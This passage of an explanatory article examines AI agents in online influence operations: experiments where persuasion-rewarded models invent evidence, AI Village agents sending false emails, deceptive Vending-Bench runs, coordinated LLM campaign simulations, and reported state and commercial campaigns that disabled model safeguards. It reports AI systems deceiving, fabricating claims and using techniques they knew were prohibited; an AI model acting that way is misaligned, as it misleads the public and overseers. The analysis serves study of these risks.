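The models were also small. El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but they compared only how often it won, not how often it made things up. The service rejected their election training job as unsafe but accepted the ones for sales and social media. An operator with an open-weight model wouldn't face such a refusal. Cost wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, since one training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

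### Rewarding belief instead of likes

The ferry owner also wanted readers to think badly of the rival, and a reward for changing beliefs seems to lead an agent to make more things up than a reward for likes does. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn the juror gave its probability of convicting, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability.

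The fixed list makes inventions easier to identify than in an open debate, because any evidence that isn't on it is fabricated. One case concerned a killing in Hammersmith in 1804, during a ghost scare. A model playing the prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night, which the evidence didn't establish.

Before training, the prosecutor fabricated about one claim per trial against a stubborn juror, who started with a 10% chance of convicting. After 100 training steps, it fabricated more than six. It then raised the stubborn juror's probability of convicting by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 49 for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 37 for the 8-billion one. The trained 4-billion model used false information in 73% of trials against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials against the stubborn one. This suggests that an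 agent trying to convert opponents has more reason to make things up than one that only has to please people who already agree with it.

Across 8,800 trials, Wei and colleagues also examined which techniques were associated with larger changes in belief, controlling for the strength of each case. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the strongest, but logical argument also worked. The reward did not distinguish between these techniques, so the model could learn whichever was easiest to find.

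Telling the models which techniques were unacceptable reduced their use at first, but most of the improvement disappeared during training. The models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a technique was prohibited just before they used it. Subtracting points for each unacceptable technique worked better, cutting the number used per trial by more than half. It also limited the gain in persuasion to about 27%, and it reduced coercion more than it reduced distortions such as invented evidence.

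The same language model played the jurors and judged which claims were fabricated, so the experiment has the same weakness as the likes experiment. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives it some support from a different setting, reporting that agents trained to get the best price in a negotiation became deceptive without any special reward for deceiving. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though training the models towards honesty did make them lie less often. Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of reinforcement learning for 100 steps, so deception may need more training to appear, or the task may matter.

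### Agents that were only told to be popular

Most operators would probably take an existing model and tell it to win an audience, as the ferry agent's operator did, rather than train their own. The closest public trial is the AI Village, in which language models from several companies each have a computer and internet access, share a chat, and pursue open-ended goals over weeks. One goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. An earlier goal was to reduce global poverty, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 responded by building a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim.

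*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025) describes how four Claude models promoted their work over two weeks. They tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most of the emails contained falsehoods. The charity Heifer International turned down the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. Dozens of emails later, Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Its memory file contained both the rejection and the claim of validation.

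No such misunderstanding affected the emails about the puzzle game, but they still became less accurate, usually after the first five or ten. One claimed that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up player numbers and quotes from satisfied teachers, and its reasoning contained only a note about "traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Tekofsky found no case in which an agent wrote down an intention to lie. OpenAI's GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones.

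Nobody ran the same agents without a goal, so the trial can't show how much of this the goal caused. A six-month experiment with radio stations suggests that agents left running for a long time can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with deception. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the startup Andon Labs gave each of four models a station, $20 and the job of finding sponsors. xAI's Grok invented sponsorship deals, but it also repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days. Gemini used a catchphrase in 99% of its broadcasts for just as long. OpenAI's model ran a quiet and competent station. The only real sponsorship across the four stations was worth $45.

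Larger models do not reliably behave better under a commercial goal. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all deceived others in the simulation. It found no deception by Opus 4.8, which also performed worse. Two months later, Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The goal was the same each time, so the differences come from how Anthropic built and trained the models. An operator who changes models may therefore get a more or less truthful page without changing the instructions.

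### When forging a story pays

Suppose a true story earns a page 100 views and a forged one earns 150. If someone exposes the forgery, the page loses followers, and with them 200 future views. With a probability p of exposure, a forged story is worth 150 − 200p on average, so forging pays when

150 − 200p > 100, or p < 0.25

Now suppose the account is disposable, and losing it means losing only 20 views. The forgery is then worth 150 − 20p views, which is still 130 if exposure is certain, so forging is always the better choice for the agent. More generally, the break-even probability of exposure is the extra views from forging divided by the views lost through exposure. Forging brings 50 extra views here, so if exposure loses the agent fewer than 50, better detection can't make honesty the better choice.

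The ferry page fits both cases at different times. While it is growing towards 100,000 followers, exposure would do a lot of damage, so its operator has good reason to keep most of the page accurate. By the day before the licensing board decides, the page has nearly done its job and the operator would lose almost nothing by losing it. A page with a good record could therefore publish its worst forgery at the end.

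The risk of detection can also push an agent towards leaving facts out instead of making them up. Suppose an accurate story that misleads by omission gets 140 views and has a 5% chance of losing the page 200, for an average gain of 130. If a forgery gets 150 views but has a 20% chance of the same loss, its average gain is 110. Both gain more than the true story, but the omission gains the most, so a page that maximises views would switch from forgeries to omissions as fact-checkers improved.

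All this assumes that the agent's goal accounts for the damage from being caught. In the likes experiment it didn't, since no reader could discover a false figure and no post affected the next one. A goal that counted only views and shares on a real page would also leave out this damage, unless being caught quickly reduced them.

In 2018 Kopp, Korb and Mills published a simulation of how deception affects a whole population. Korb's *We made deceptive robots to see why fake news spreads* describes simple programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players both do fairly well if they cooperate, but either does better by betraying a partner who cooperates. Some of the programs could deceive, either by confusing an opponent about their intentions or by passing as cooperative. The simulation subtracted a penalty from the deceiver's winnings for each deception. Cooperation disappeared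 when there was no penalty, and the deceivers died out when the penalty was large enough.

Their deceivers were penalized every time, whether or not anyone caught them, but it is easy to convert between the two set-ups. A 25% chance of losing 200 views is an average loss of 50 views, the same as a flat penalty of 50 views per forgery. Korb counts fines, bans, production expenses and embarrassment among the real-life costs. An agent reduces the production expenses, and an operator who hasn't read the article may not be very embarrassed by it. Korb recommends raising the cost of producing fake news and especially of distributing it, which fits the example. However, a larger fine for an account the operator was going to abandon anyway has no effect unless someone can find the operator.

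In the simulation, deceivers could also badly disrupt cooperation when they were less than 1% of the population. Korb infers from this that very little fake news is needed to prevent agreement in a public debate. Inferring this from programs playing a game with fixed payoffs is a large step, and the Internet Research Agency's weak results don't support it.

### Order, reward or error

An agent may produce a false story because the client ordered it, because the agent is rewarded for popularity, or because the model made an error. These causes can produce identical text. When the post about Quetta gave 80 deaths instead of at least 78, the model might have learned that larger numbers attract likes, or it might just have rounded badly.

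An agent can mislead people simply because it was told to, without a popularity goal. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories when the models were told to argue for one and allowed to invent evidence. Agents can also deceive without being told to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for resources in a simulated world and announce their attacks in advance. Some deceived the others without permission to lie. Explicit permission made deception more frequent, mainly in the form of bluffs and diversions.

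Agents also make plain errors that have nothing to do with an audience. *New sources of inaccuracy* treats AI hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output, as a separate kind of misinformation because nobody intends to deceive. Before training, 1.66% of Qwen's posts had stray figures, and most of these were errors of this kind, though even the untrained model was told to get likes. Inventing an email address can't make an agent more popular, yet the AI Village agents made up most of the addresses they wrote to, and only a few dozen of their 300 messages reached anyone.

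The reward can also cause errors. Wei and colleagues took claims their prosecutor models had fabricated and asked the same models whether each was an accurate fact about the case. The models sometimes judged their own fabrications to be true, more often when asked in the middle of the trial than outside it. They also got worse at recognising a given set of fabrications as training went on. To test whether the models fabricated because they couldn't recognise fabrications, the researchers trained them to spot them. Their accuracy became almost perfect, but they still used unacceptable techniques about as often as before.

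An investigator with enough of an agent's output could check whether its falsehoods favor the client. Plain errors should help and hurt the client about equally, and should appear in the tide tables as well as in the stories about breakdowns. If the agent was ordered to damage the rival, the falsehoods should be mainly about the rival. If it was given only a follower target, they could be about anything that people share, and the agent would have as much reason to invent a fire on the client's boats as on the rival's.

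## How much of a campaign can agents run without people?

Agents can run almost all of a campaign in a simulation, and at least one company has let them choose topics and post by themselves on real social networks. It is less clear whether anyone has run a whole influence operation this way. Unnamed American officials believe Iran did so in the first half of 2026, but the company that removed the Iranian accounts described an operation run by people who used AI for some of the content.

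A campaign takes more work than the ferry agent's single page. Somebody has to obtain accounts, agree on a message, make the accounts support each other and change course when a message fails. The Internet Research Agency needed a large staff for this. Language models can clearly do the writing, but it is uncertain whether they can do the other jobs.

### Fifty accounts and one hidden hashtag

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can coordinate without a person directing them. The researchers built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 accounts, all run by Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American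 election. Half of these agents leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against.

The simulation ran for 50 rounds. In each one, an agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, half of them from accounts it followed, and could write a post, comment, re-share something or follow somebody. Orlando and colleagues varied how much the campaign agents knew about each other:

- With a shared goal, each agent knew the aim and the hashtag, but not which other accounts were working for the campaign.
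- With known teammates, each agent also had the names of the other nine.
- With joint planning, the agents also held a private discussion every five rounds. They saw figures on how their posts had done, each proposed three ideas, and a separate program sent the five most popular ideas back to everyone.

The table gives averages over three runs of each version.

| | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
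|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to each other | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Possible links between campaign agents that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts on the network with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
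| Average number of posts in the chain a campaign post started | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

The agents coordinated a lot even when they shared only a goal. Nine of the other 49 accounts were teammates, so an agent re-sharing at random would have picked a teammate about 18% of the time. These agents did so 82% of the time. They probably recognised each other by the hashtag, since nobody else was using it at first. Ten agents can form 90 one-way links, so the increase from 74% to 89% is a rise from about 67 links to about 80.

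Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling the agents who their teammates were worked nearly as well as letting them plan together. This is true of ties within the group, which were about equally strong in both versions. Outside the group, knowing the names produced about 40% of the gain in hashtag use that joint planning did, and about 60% of the gain in re-shares by ordinary users. These fractions are uncertain because hashtag use varied widely between the three runs with a shared goal (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points), and its rise from 42% to 47% could easily be chance.

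It is also unclear whether the names alone made the difference. The main text says that no version gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says that the version with known teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, those agents received both a list of allies and a request to work with them, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The appendix also says that a random draw determined which kinds of action an agent took, while the model wrote the content. The agents were therefore independent mostly in what they wrote and whom they supported.

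One agent re-shared a post because it "strongly supports my teammate's message". In the planning sessions, the agents decided to boost posts that were already doing well, repeat the same key phrases, promote each other and reply to outsiders who seemed receptive. Orlando and colleagues note that real influence operations use the same tactics. Language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of such operations, so the agents may have been recalling known tactics rather than discovering them. That would matter little to an operator, who only needs the tactics to work.

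### What simulated readers can't settle

No person read any of these posts. The simulated ordinary users ran on the same model as the campaigners, which may make them unusually receptive to its writing style. Simulated audiences do have some value, since El and Zou's simulated shoppers predicted fairly well which sales pitches real people preferred. But the people in that test had to choose between two texts, while someone scrolling through a real feed can ignore a post and usually does.

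The campaign also ran in an easy environment. One account in five belonged to it, whereas a real operation on a large platform is a tiny part of what people see. No moderators removed accounts, and the agents didn't have to open accounts or hide where they were. The simulation therefore tests how agents divide up the work once they are established on a network, which is only part of a campaign.

Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that using the hashtag didn't mean agreeing with it. Ordinary users who shared the campaign's politics took it up quickly, with more than 80% doing so after seeing at most ten campaign posts. Opponents needed to see many more. Joint planning brought opponents to the hashtag faster than the other versions did, but the range of users who engaged with the campaign barely changed. A score for how evenly that engagement was spread across users was 0.62 with a shared goal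 and 0.61 with joint planning. Coordination increased re-shares without making the audience more varied, a problem the Internet Research Agency also had.

Finally, nobody checked whether the agents in the simulation invented anything to promote their candidate. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors invented evidence when rewarded for changing beliefs, so a group of agents with a similar reward might do so too, and re-share each other's inventions. No one has shown this for the campaign agents.

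### The warnings about swarms

The idea that groups of agents could take over influence work became prominent through a paper that Schroeder and colleagues published in *Science* on 22 January 2026, after circulating it in 2025. Its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa and Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that

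1. keep lasting identities and memories,
2. work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
3. adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
4. need minimal human oversight, and
5. can work across several platforms.

Orlando's campaign agents had memories, a shared objective and no human supervisor, but they worked on a single simulated platform. Their posts had a similarity of about 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users. The similarity rose slightly as the agents coordinated more. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to be hard to detect because their accounts will look independent. Orlando's agents were not told to look independent, so the similarity of their posts may reflect their instructions more than their abilities.

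Looking independent matters because people treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose a resident of the port city thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's ferries are unsafe, and that a passenger is twice as likely to post a complaint if they are unsafe as if they are safe. Five independent complaints multiply the odds by 2 five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a probability of 78%, even if no single complaint is persuasive. But if one agent wrote all five and would have written them whether or not the ferries were safe, the resident should stay at 10%. Schroeder and colleagues call this kind of effect synthetic consensus, and they argue that it also damages the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many independent guesses to average out to a good one.

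They expect one person to be able to direct thousands of such personas, and swarms to run millions of small experiments on which wording works. These are projections, and they say the harms depend on platforms continuing to reward coordinated posting. But they also say that if fake accounts drove large numbers of users away, platforms would lose money and have a reason to act.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because the discovery of a fake campaign makes people doubt genuine accounts too. This changes the earlier calculation of when forging a story pays, which treated exposure as a loss to the page. If a client wants general distrust, getting caught could be worth something, so better detection would deter that client less. General distrust wouldn't help the ferry owner, because it would give residents no particular reason to turn against the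 rival.

Some campaigns may not need human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copies articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few visitors, so they are probably meant for the software that collects text for training language models. An operator who succeeded would influence what chatbots later tell people. This purpose is inferred from how the sites look, but there is some evidence that the method could work. In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite a finding that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made open-weight models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders.

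That paper, which shares only two authors with the first, is the closest thing to a reply to the swarm warning. It keeps the concern but narrows the claim. It finds no clear evidence of autonomous swarms at scale. Under its definition, agents form a swarm only if they adapt, remember and divide up the work among themselves with less human direction than ordinary operations need. This excludes a flood of AI-written political posts, fake accounts that repeat messages on a fixed schedule, and people who use a model to manage many accounts.

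The African setting also gives reasons for doubt that the first paper doesn't discuss. Models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, so an unsupervised agent is more likely to make obvious mistakes. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most common news source in a survey of 38 African countries. But the people who are online include journalists, officials and teachers, who pass on what they read, and the shortage of data in these languages weakens moderation software as well as the agents.

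Experiments have shown that small models on ordinary computers can write short political messages in the voice of a chosen persona. Schroeder and colleagues caution that these results don't establish what a complete campaign would cost, and that nobody has tested these models in a real, coordinated campaign.

### The campaigns that officials described

American officials and security researchers told the New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models and released hundreds of them (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, 18 September 2026). The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated the messages. The officials called it one of the first times that agents on Chinese models had handled every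 stage of a campaign, but the Turkish outlet Anews, in its summary *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), wrote that they had handled "nearly the entire process".

The officials, who spoke anonymously, called the campaigns crude and said that in most cases the people running the systems had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. So people chose the model, altered it and started it, even if they did little afterwards. A longer reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reports that investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and the two Israeli ones to private companies. It gives almost no detail about what the Chinese campaign did, so the evidence about autonomy comes from the Iranian and Israeli campaigns.

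### IntelEye's thousand accounts

In the best-documented case, IntelEye used a model to choose what to post for and against the Israeli prime minister before the October 2026 election. Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware company that the United States has blacklisted, founded IntelEye in 2023. Co-founder Maor Sellek confirmed that the model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ynet reports that he also conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms.

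According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation (2026), Sellek said IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the company's automatic systems had removed most of the accounts, which may be one reason so few worked. Sellek also said the agents' comments, which were meant to boost engagement, were not very successful.

An American security official said the campaign began differently, with the agents themselves creating thousands of accounts. The difference matters for the claim that agents handled every stage, because if IntelEye bought the accounts, people did one of the hardest jobs or paid others to do it. Ready-made accounts seem easy to find. In its August 2026 *Adversarial Threat Report*, Meta describes removing about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably as stock for later use.

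Posting on both sides fits Sellek's explanation that this was defensive research, since a client would normally want one side to win. It would also fit an attempt to stir up argument. The people who read the comments didn't know they were in an experiment, and the effect on them doesn't depend on why the company ran it. Sellek has an interest in stressing that the model chose the words, because that makes the company's part look smaller. But Sellek also had an interest in saying the experiment was under control, so the admission that nobody was directly involved in choosing the texts is fairly credible.

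IntelEye's case is good evidence that agents can choose subjects and post from about 1,000 accounts, but only weak evidence that this achieves anything.

### Two descriptions of the Iranian network

The Iranian campaign worried the officials most. They said its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts during the first half of 2026.

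Meta had described a very similar network a month earlier. It removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The removed accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted anti-Republican content. The two networks are almost certainly the same. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* identifies the Iranian campaign as one that the American news site Axios had already covered, and Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* is about Meta's 35 accounts.

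The New York Times reported that agents opened and ran the accounts, whereas Meta said "operators" managed the fake personas, approached real users and produced the posts, some of them "AI-generated". Meta attributed the network to people in Iran without saying that the state was behind it. Axios, which got the news from Meta first, said the tactics were not especially novel.

Several explanations could reconcile the two. Meta sees what an account does, but a meme posted at noon from an American internet address looks much the same whether a person, a timer or an agent posted it. Intelligence agencies may have seen the Iranian machines or messages and so know more. The officials may also have been describing accounts on X and TikTok, which Meta doesn't run. Or they may have described all the campaigns together, in which case details from the Israeli experiment could have influenced how they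 described the Iranian campaign.

In the same document, Meta's investigators report that accounts in other networks posted by script and that one network produced comments automatically. They mention no such automation in the Iranian network, which counts somewhat against full autonomy, though they may have left it out or missed it. On the four-level scale of autonomy that Schroeder and colleagues use, Meta's description would put the network on the second level, invented personas that people direct, and the officials' description would put it on the third, agents that adjust their own messages. Only the operators' records could settle how autonomous the network was, because they would show what instructions the agents had and how often someone stepped in.

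The dispute affects who is to blame. If Meta is right, a person chose to publish each post or at least could have read it, and the ordinary idea of lying applies. If the officials are right, thousands of others might have seen a false claim before the people in Iran did.

The campaign doesn't look very effective in either version. Meta told Axios that its reach was "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". The accounts wrote directly to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose working together, and none agreed. Still, state-backed campaigns usually have low reach, so tens of thousands of followers is better than most achieve.

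### AI as infrastructure

Meta describes a wider shift from AI as a tool for generating content to AI "as infrastructure". AI used this way is part of a system that takes in a topic or another user's post, writes a response, publishes it and moves on to the next one. Meta's example is a commercial network from Israel that used an AI company's service to mass-produce comments. The Times of Israel treats this as a separate campaign from IntelEye's.

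Meta says that such systems work "with minimal human intervention per unit of output", which describes supervised pipelines as well as agents that choose their own topics. Someone who writes 50 comments a day by hand makes at least one decision for every comment. If the same person spends the morning choosing a message and a list of pages, and a program then posts 5,000 comments about it, the person has made perhaps two decisions, or one for every 2,500 comments. Human involvement per comment can therefore fall almost to zero while a person still controls everything the campaign says.

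Meta found generative AI in every network it disrupted and described in the report, with uses ranging from simple profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. One Russian network made what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas", invented people with matching photos, videos, biographies and research articles. Keeping a fictional person's face the same across many videos used to take a lot of work.

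People still did much of the planning in these operations. Before the Hungarian election, a Russian network reactivated dormant Facebook pages, some of which it had created months earlier and filled with legitimate news. It renamed them all at once just before it began promoting fabricated stories. The ferry page's operator would be doing something similar by saving the worst forgery for the day before the licence decision. An agent could probably follow such a plan, but Meta attributes this one to human operators.

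Meta also reports that it has not yet seen criminals or influence operators use agents (systems that plan, carry out several steps and adapt by themselves) "extensively at scale". It says human, technical and organisational bottlenecks make full automation difficult, and it expects its advantage over attackers to be temporary. Meta sees only its own platforms and has an interest in presenting its defences as effective. But the experiments and reported campaigns are consistent with its assessment, since agents have done well at writing and supporting each other, and less well at obtaining working accounts and winning over people who weren't already sympathetic.

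People may stay involved even after agents can do every step, because a real person's reputation is useful. Schroeder and colleagues describe "cyborg" propaganda, in which a central system drafts many versions of a message and real people with established accounts choose one, edit it and post it under their own names. In the ferry case, the marketing firm could pay a few well-known residents to post the agent's complaints about the rival. Readers who looked them up would find real people who had lived in the city for years.

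## Who orders such operations, and what do they get?

States order many of these operations, and political and commercial clients buy others from firms that sell influence. Advertisers also pay for a lot of fake news, usually without knowing it. Buyers mostly get large numbers of posts and some followers, and a few have drawn a public response from a government. There is much less evidence that any of these operations changed what people think.

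### States and the firms they hire

Several of the Russian operations that Meta exposed in August 2026 went through companies or freelancers. The Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations firm, and ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, have both worked on Doppelganger, a long-running campaign that relies on imitation websites. Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog campaign also used the same contractor. Meta linked another network, run from France and Spain and aimed at France and seven African countries, to freelancers who were probably working for people in Russia. An order can therefore pass through an agency and a PR firm before it reaches whoever writes the posts.

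Doppelganger's results on Meta's sites look very poor. Its ads are images with a few words on them and no links, and it builds no audience. Meta says its systems usually block the ads before anyone sees them. The campaign stopped for over a month in early 2026 and then resumed in the same way. The ads may do better elsewhere, but if Meta's description is roughly right, whoever pays for Doppelganger either doesn't check the results or judges the work by volume.

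ANO Dialog did try to measure the effect of one campaign. It placed flattering stories about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on American news sites that publish articles for a fee, and advertised at least one of the stories. At the same time it ran a survey asking whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively. The survey could show the campaign's effect only if it compared people who saw the stories with similar people who didn't, and Meta mentions no such comparison. In Moldova the operators used surveys as propaganda. They invented a research institute, asked leading questions and advertised the answers as statistics.

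### A research centre with real staff

The Russian group behind the sham research centre mentioned earlier got much more attention. OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the Russians used Clark's name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America, and it published more than 60 articles, many with original research by its unwitting local staff.

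The International Burke Institute, a cheaper Russian front that posed as an Israeli think tank, shows why operators might want real staff. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of real academics' work. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, the site credited research on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Anyone who contacted the professor could have exposed the site, whereas someone who contacted a researcher at the Social Research Center would have reached a real person who sincerely vouched for the work.

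School events, rather than the research articles, drew politicians in. The operators impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one event, and a Polish news report followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

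A Polish reporter who checked this story would have found that the school was real and had held the event. The story was false only about who had asked for the event. This makes it harder to debunk than the ferry agent's interview with an invented engineer. It resembles the article about the cancelled sailings, which also relied on an accurate report with one fact missing.

Other fakes drew official denials. 24 Chasa reports that during protests in Bolivia in May, the group spread a forged recording in which a state water company employee supposedly warned that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, the operators claimed that forged emails had led schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor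 Blackwater. OpenAI found matching stories in the Ecuadorian press and a denial by the education ministry.

The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work, so Dark Clark is better evidence of what a patient client can buy than of what an agent can do. An agent could send the emails and forge the recording, but head teachers, reporters and a politician had to do the rest.

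### Influence for hire

Influence-for-hire means influence operations that a firm sells to clients. The largest recent example Meta has reported came from Israel. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts that it traced to individuals there. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed at least one of the Pages. Meta concluded that the operators were probably working for "a number of distinct clients".

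The network's main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations, political activists and civic-minded brands. The operators surrounded these with clusters of cruder automated accounts, which used AI to write comments that fitted each post. They called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Platforms tend to show people more of what gets a response, so a busy comment section could put the main account in front of real users even if the comments persuaded nobody. This may be why the operators spent only about $100 on advertising.

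The network varied its message from place to place. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, it created brands that criticised candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of the country. It also ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in Britain and Australia, and spread partisan content in Togo and Gabon and anti-government messages in Iran and Angola. A few of its bots also appeared in the New York mayoral campaign. Meta says the operators used the same tactics everywhere. That would make it cheap to take on a new client, since the firm would need only new brands and a new message.

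Meta doesn't name the clients, and it's hard to tell from the content who they were. Someone who benefits from partisan posts in Togo didn't necessarily order them, and one client could have ordered campaigns in several countries. Some accounts may have no paying client. IntelEye's co-founder, for example, called its accounts an experiment.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a similar seller more than a year earlier. The seller ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook, each with its own politics, and used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each post. Claude also wrote the replies, in the appropriate language. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous. It was more autonomous than a supervised pipeline but less so than an agent that picks its own topics, since the seller still chose the personas and political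 aims.

The operator kept a separate set of political narratives for each client, all outside the United States. The Hacker News (2025) lists European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, which the personas either supported or undermined. Anthropic thought the narratives were consistent with state campaigns but hadn't confirmed a link, so some of these commercial clients may have been governments. None of the content went viral. The operator seems to have wanted to promote moderate views steadily over a long period, which makes commercial sense because a client can't easily check whether it worked.

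Anthropic says the personas engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. That figure mainly measures the bots' activity rather than the size of their audience. A persona that replies to 300 strangers has engaged with 300 people, even if all of them scroll past.

OpenAI thought the Iranian operation it exposed alongside Dark Clark was also consistent with the work of a hired firm, although it couldn't identify one. The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), these were small to medium outlets that mostly covered international affairs.

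Sellers may also promise more than they deliver. Vinci, a former CIA officer, describes the Chinese company GoLaxy in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*. GoLaxy advertised a system that profiles social media users, writes content for each and draws them into conversation to change their political opinions. Vinci says the company used it in Hong Kong in 2020 and before Taiwan's 2024 election, probably for the Chinese government. GoLaxy denies having done election work, built psychological profiles or deployed bots. Its advertising is weak evidence that the system works, particularly since large trials have found that using personal details adds little to persuasion.

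### Advertisers who never ordered anything

Companies that advertise online often set a budget and let software choose the websites and buy the space, a system called programmatic advertising. A website that attracts visitors can therefore earn money from companies that have never heard of it. The young people in Veles lived off this system, and a language model now does most of the work they did.

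NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tracks these businesses with Pangram Labs, which makes software that detects AI-written text. The software flags suspicious sites, and people then weed out the mistakes. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* gives the three criteria for what NewsGuard calls an AI content farm:

1. AI generates a significant share of the content.
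2. The site doesn't disclose this.
3. The layout suggests that human journalists wrote the articles.

None of the criteria requires a false story. A site that publishes accurate AI summaries under invented bylines would qualify, so there are more content farms than sites with fake news.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, had counted 3,006 content farms by 17 March 2026, up from 49 in NewsGuard's first count in May 2023. The Decoder reports that the total more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. The average over that year was at most 250 a month, and about 125 if the total only slightly more than doubled. Growth has therefore sped up, either because people are building more farms or because the new software finds more of them.

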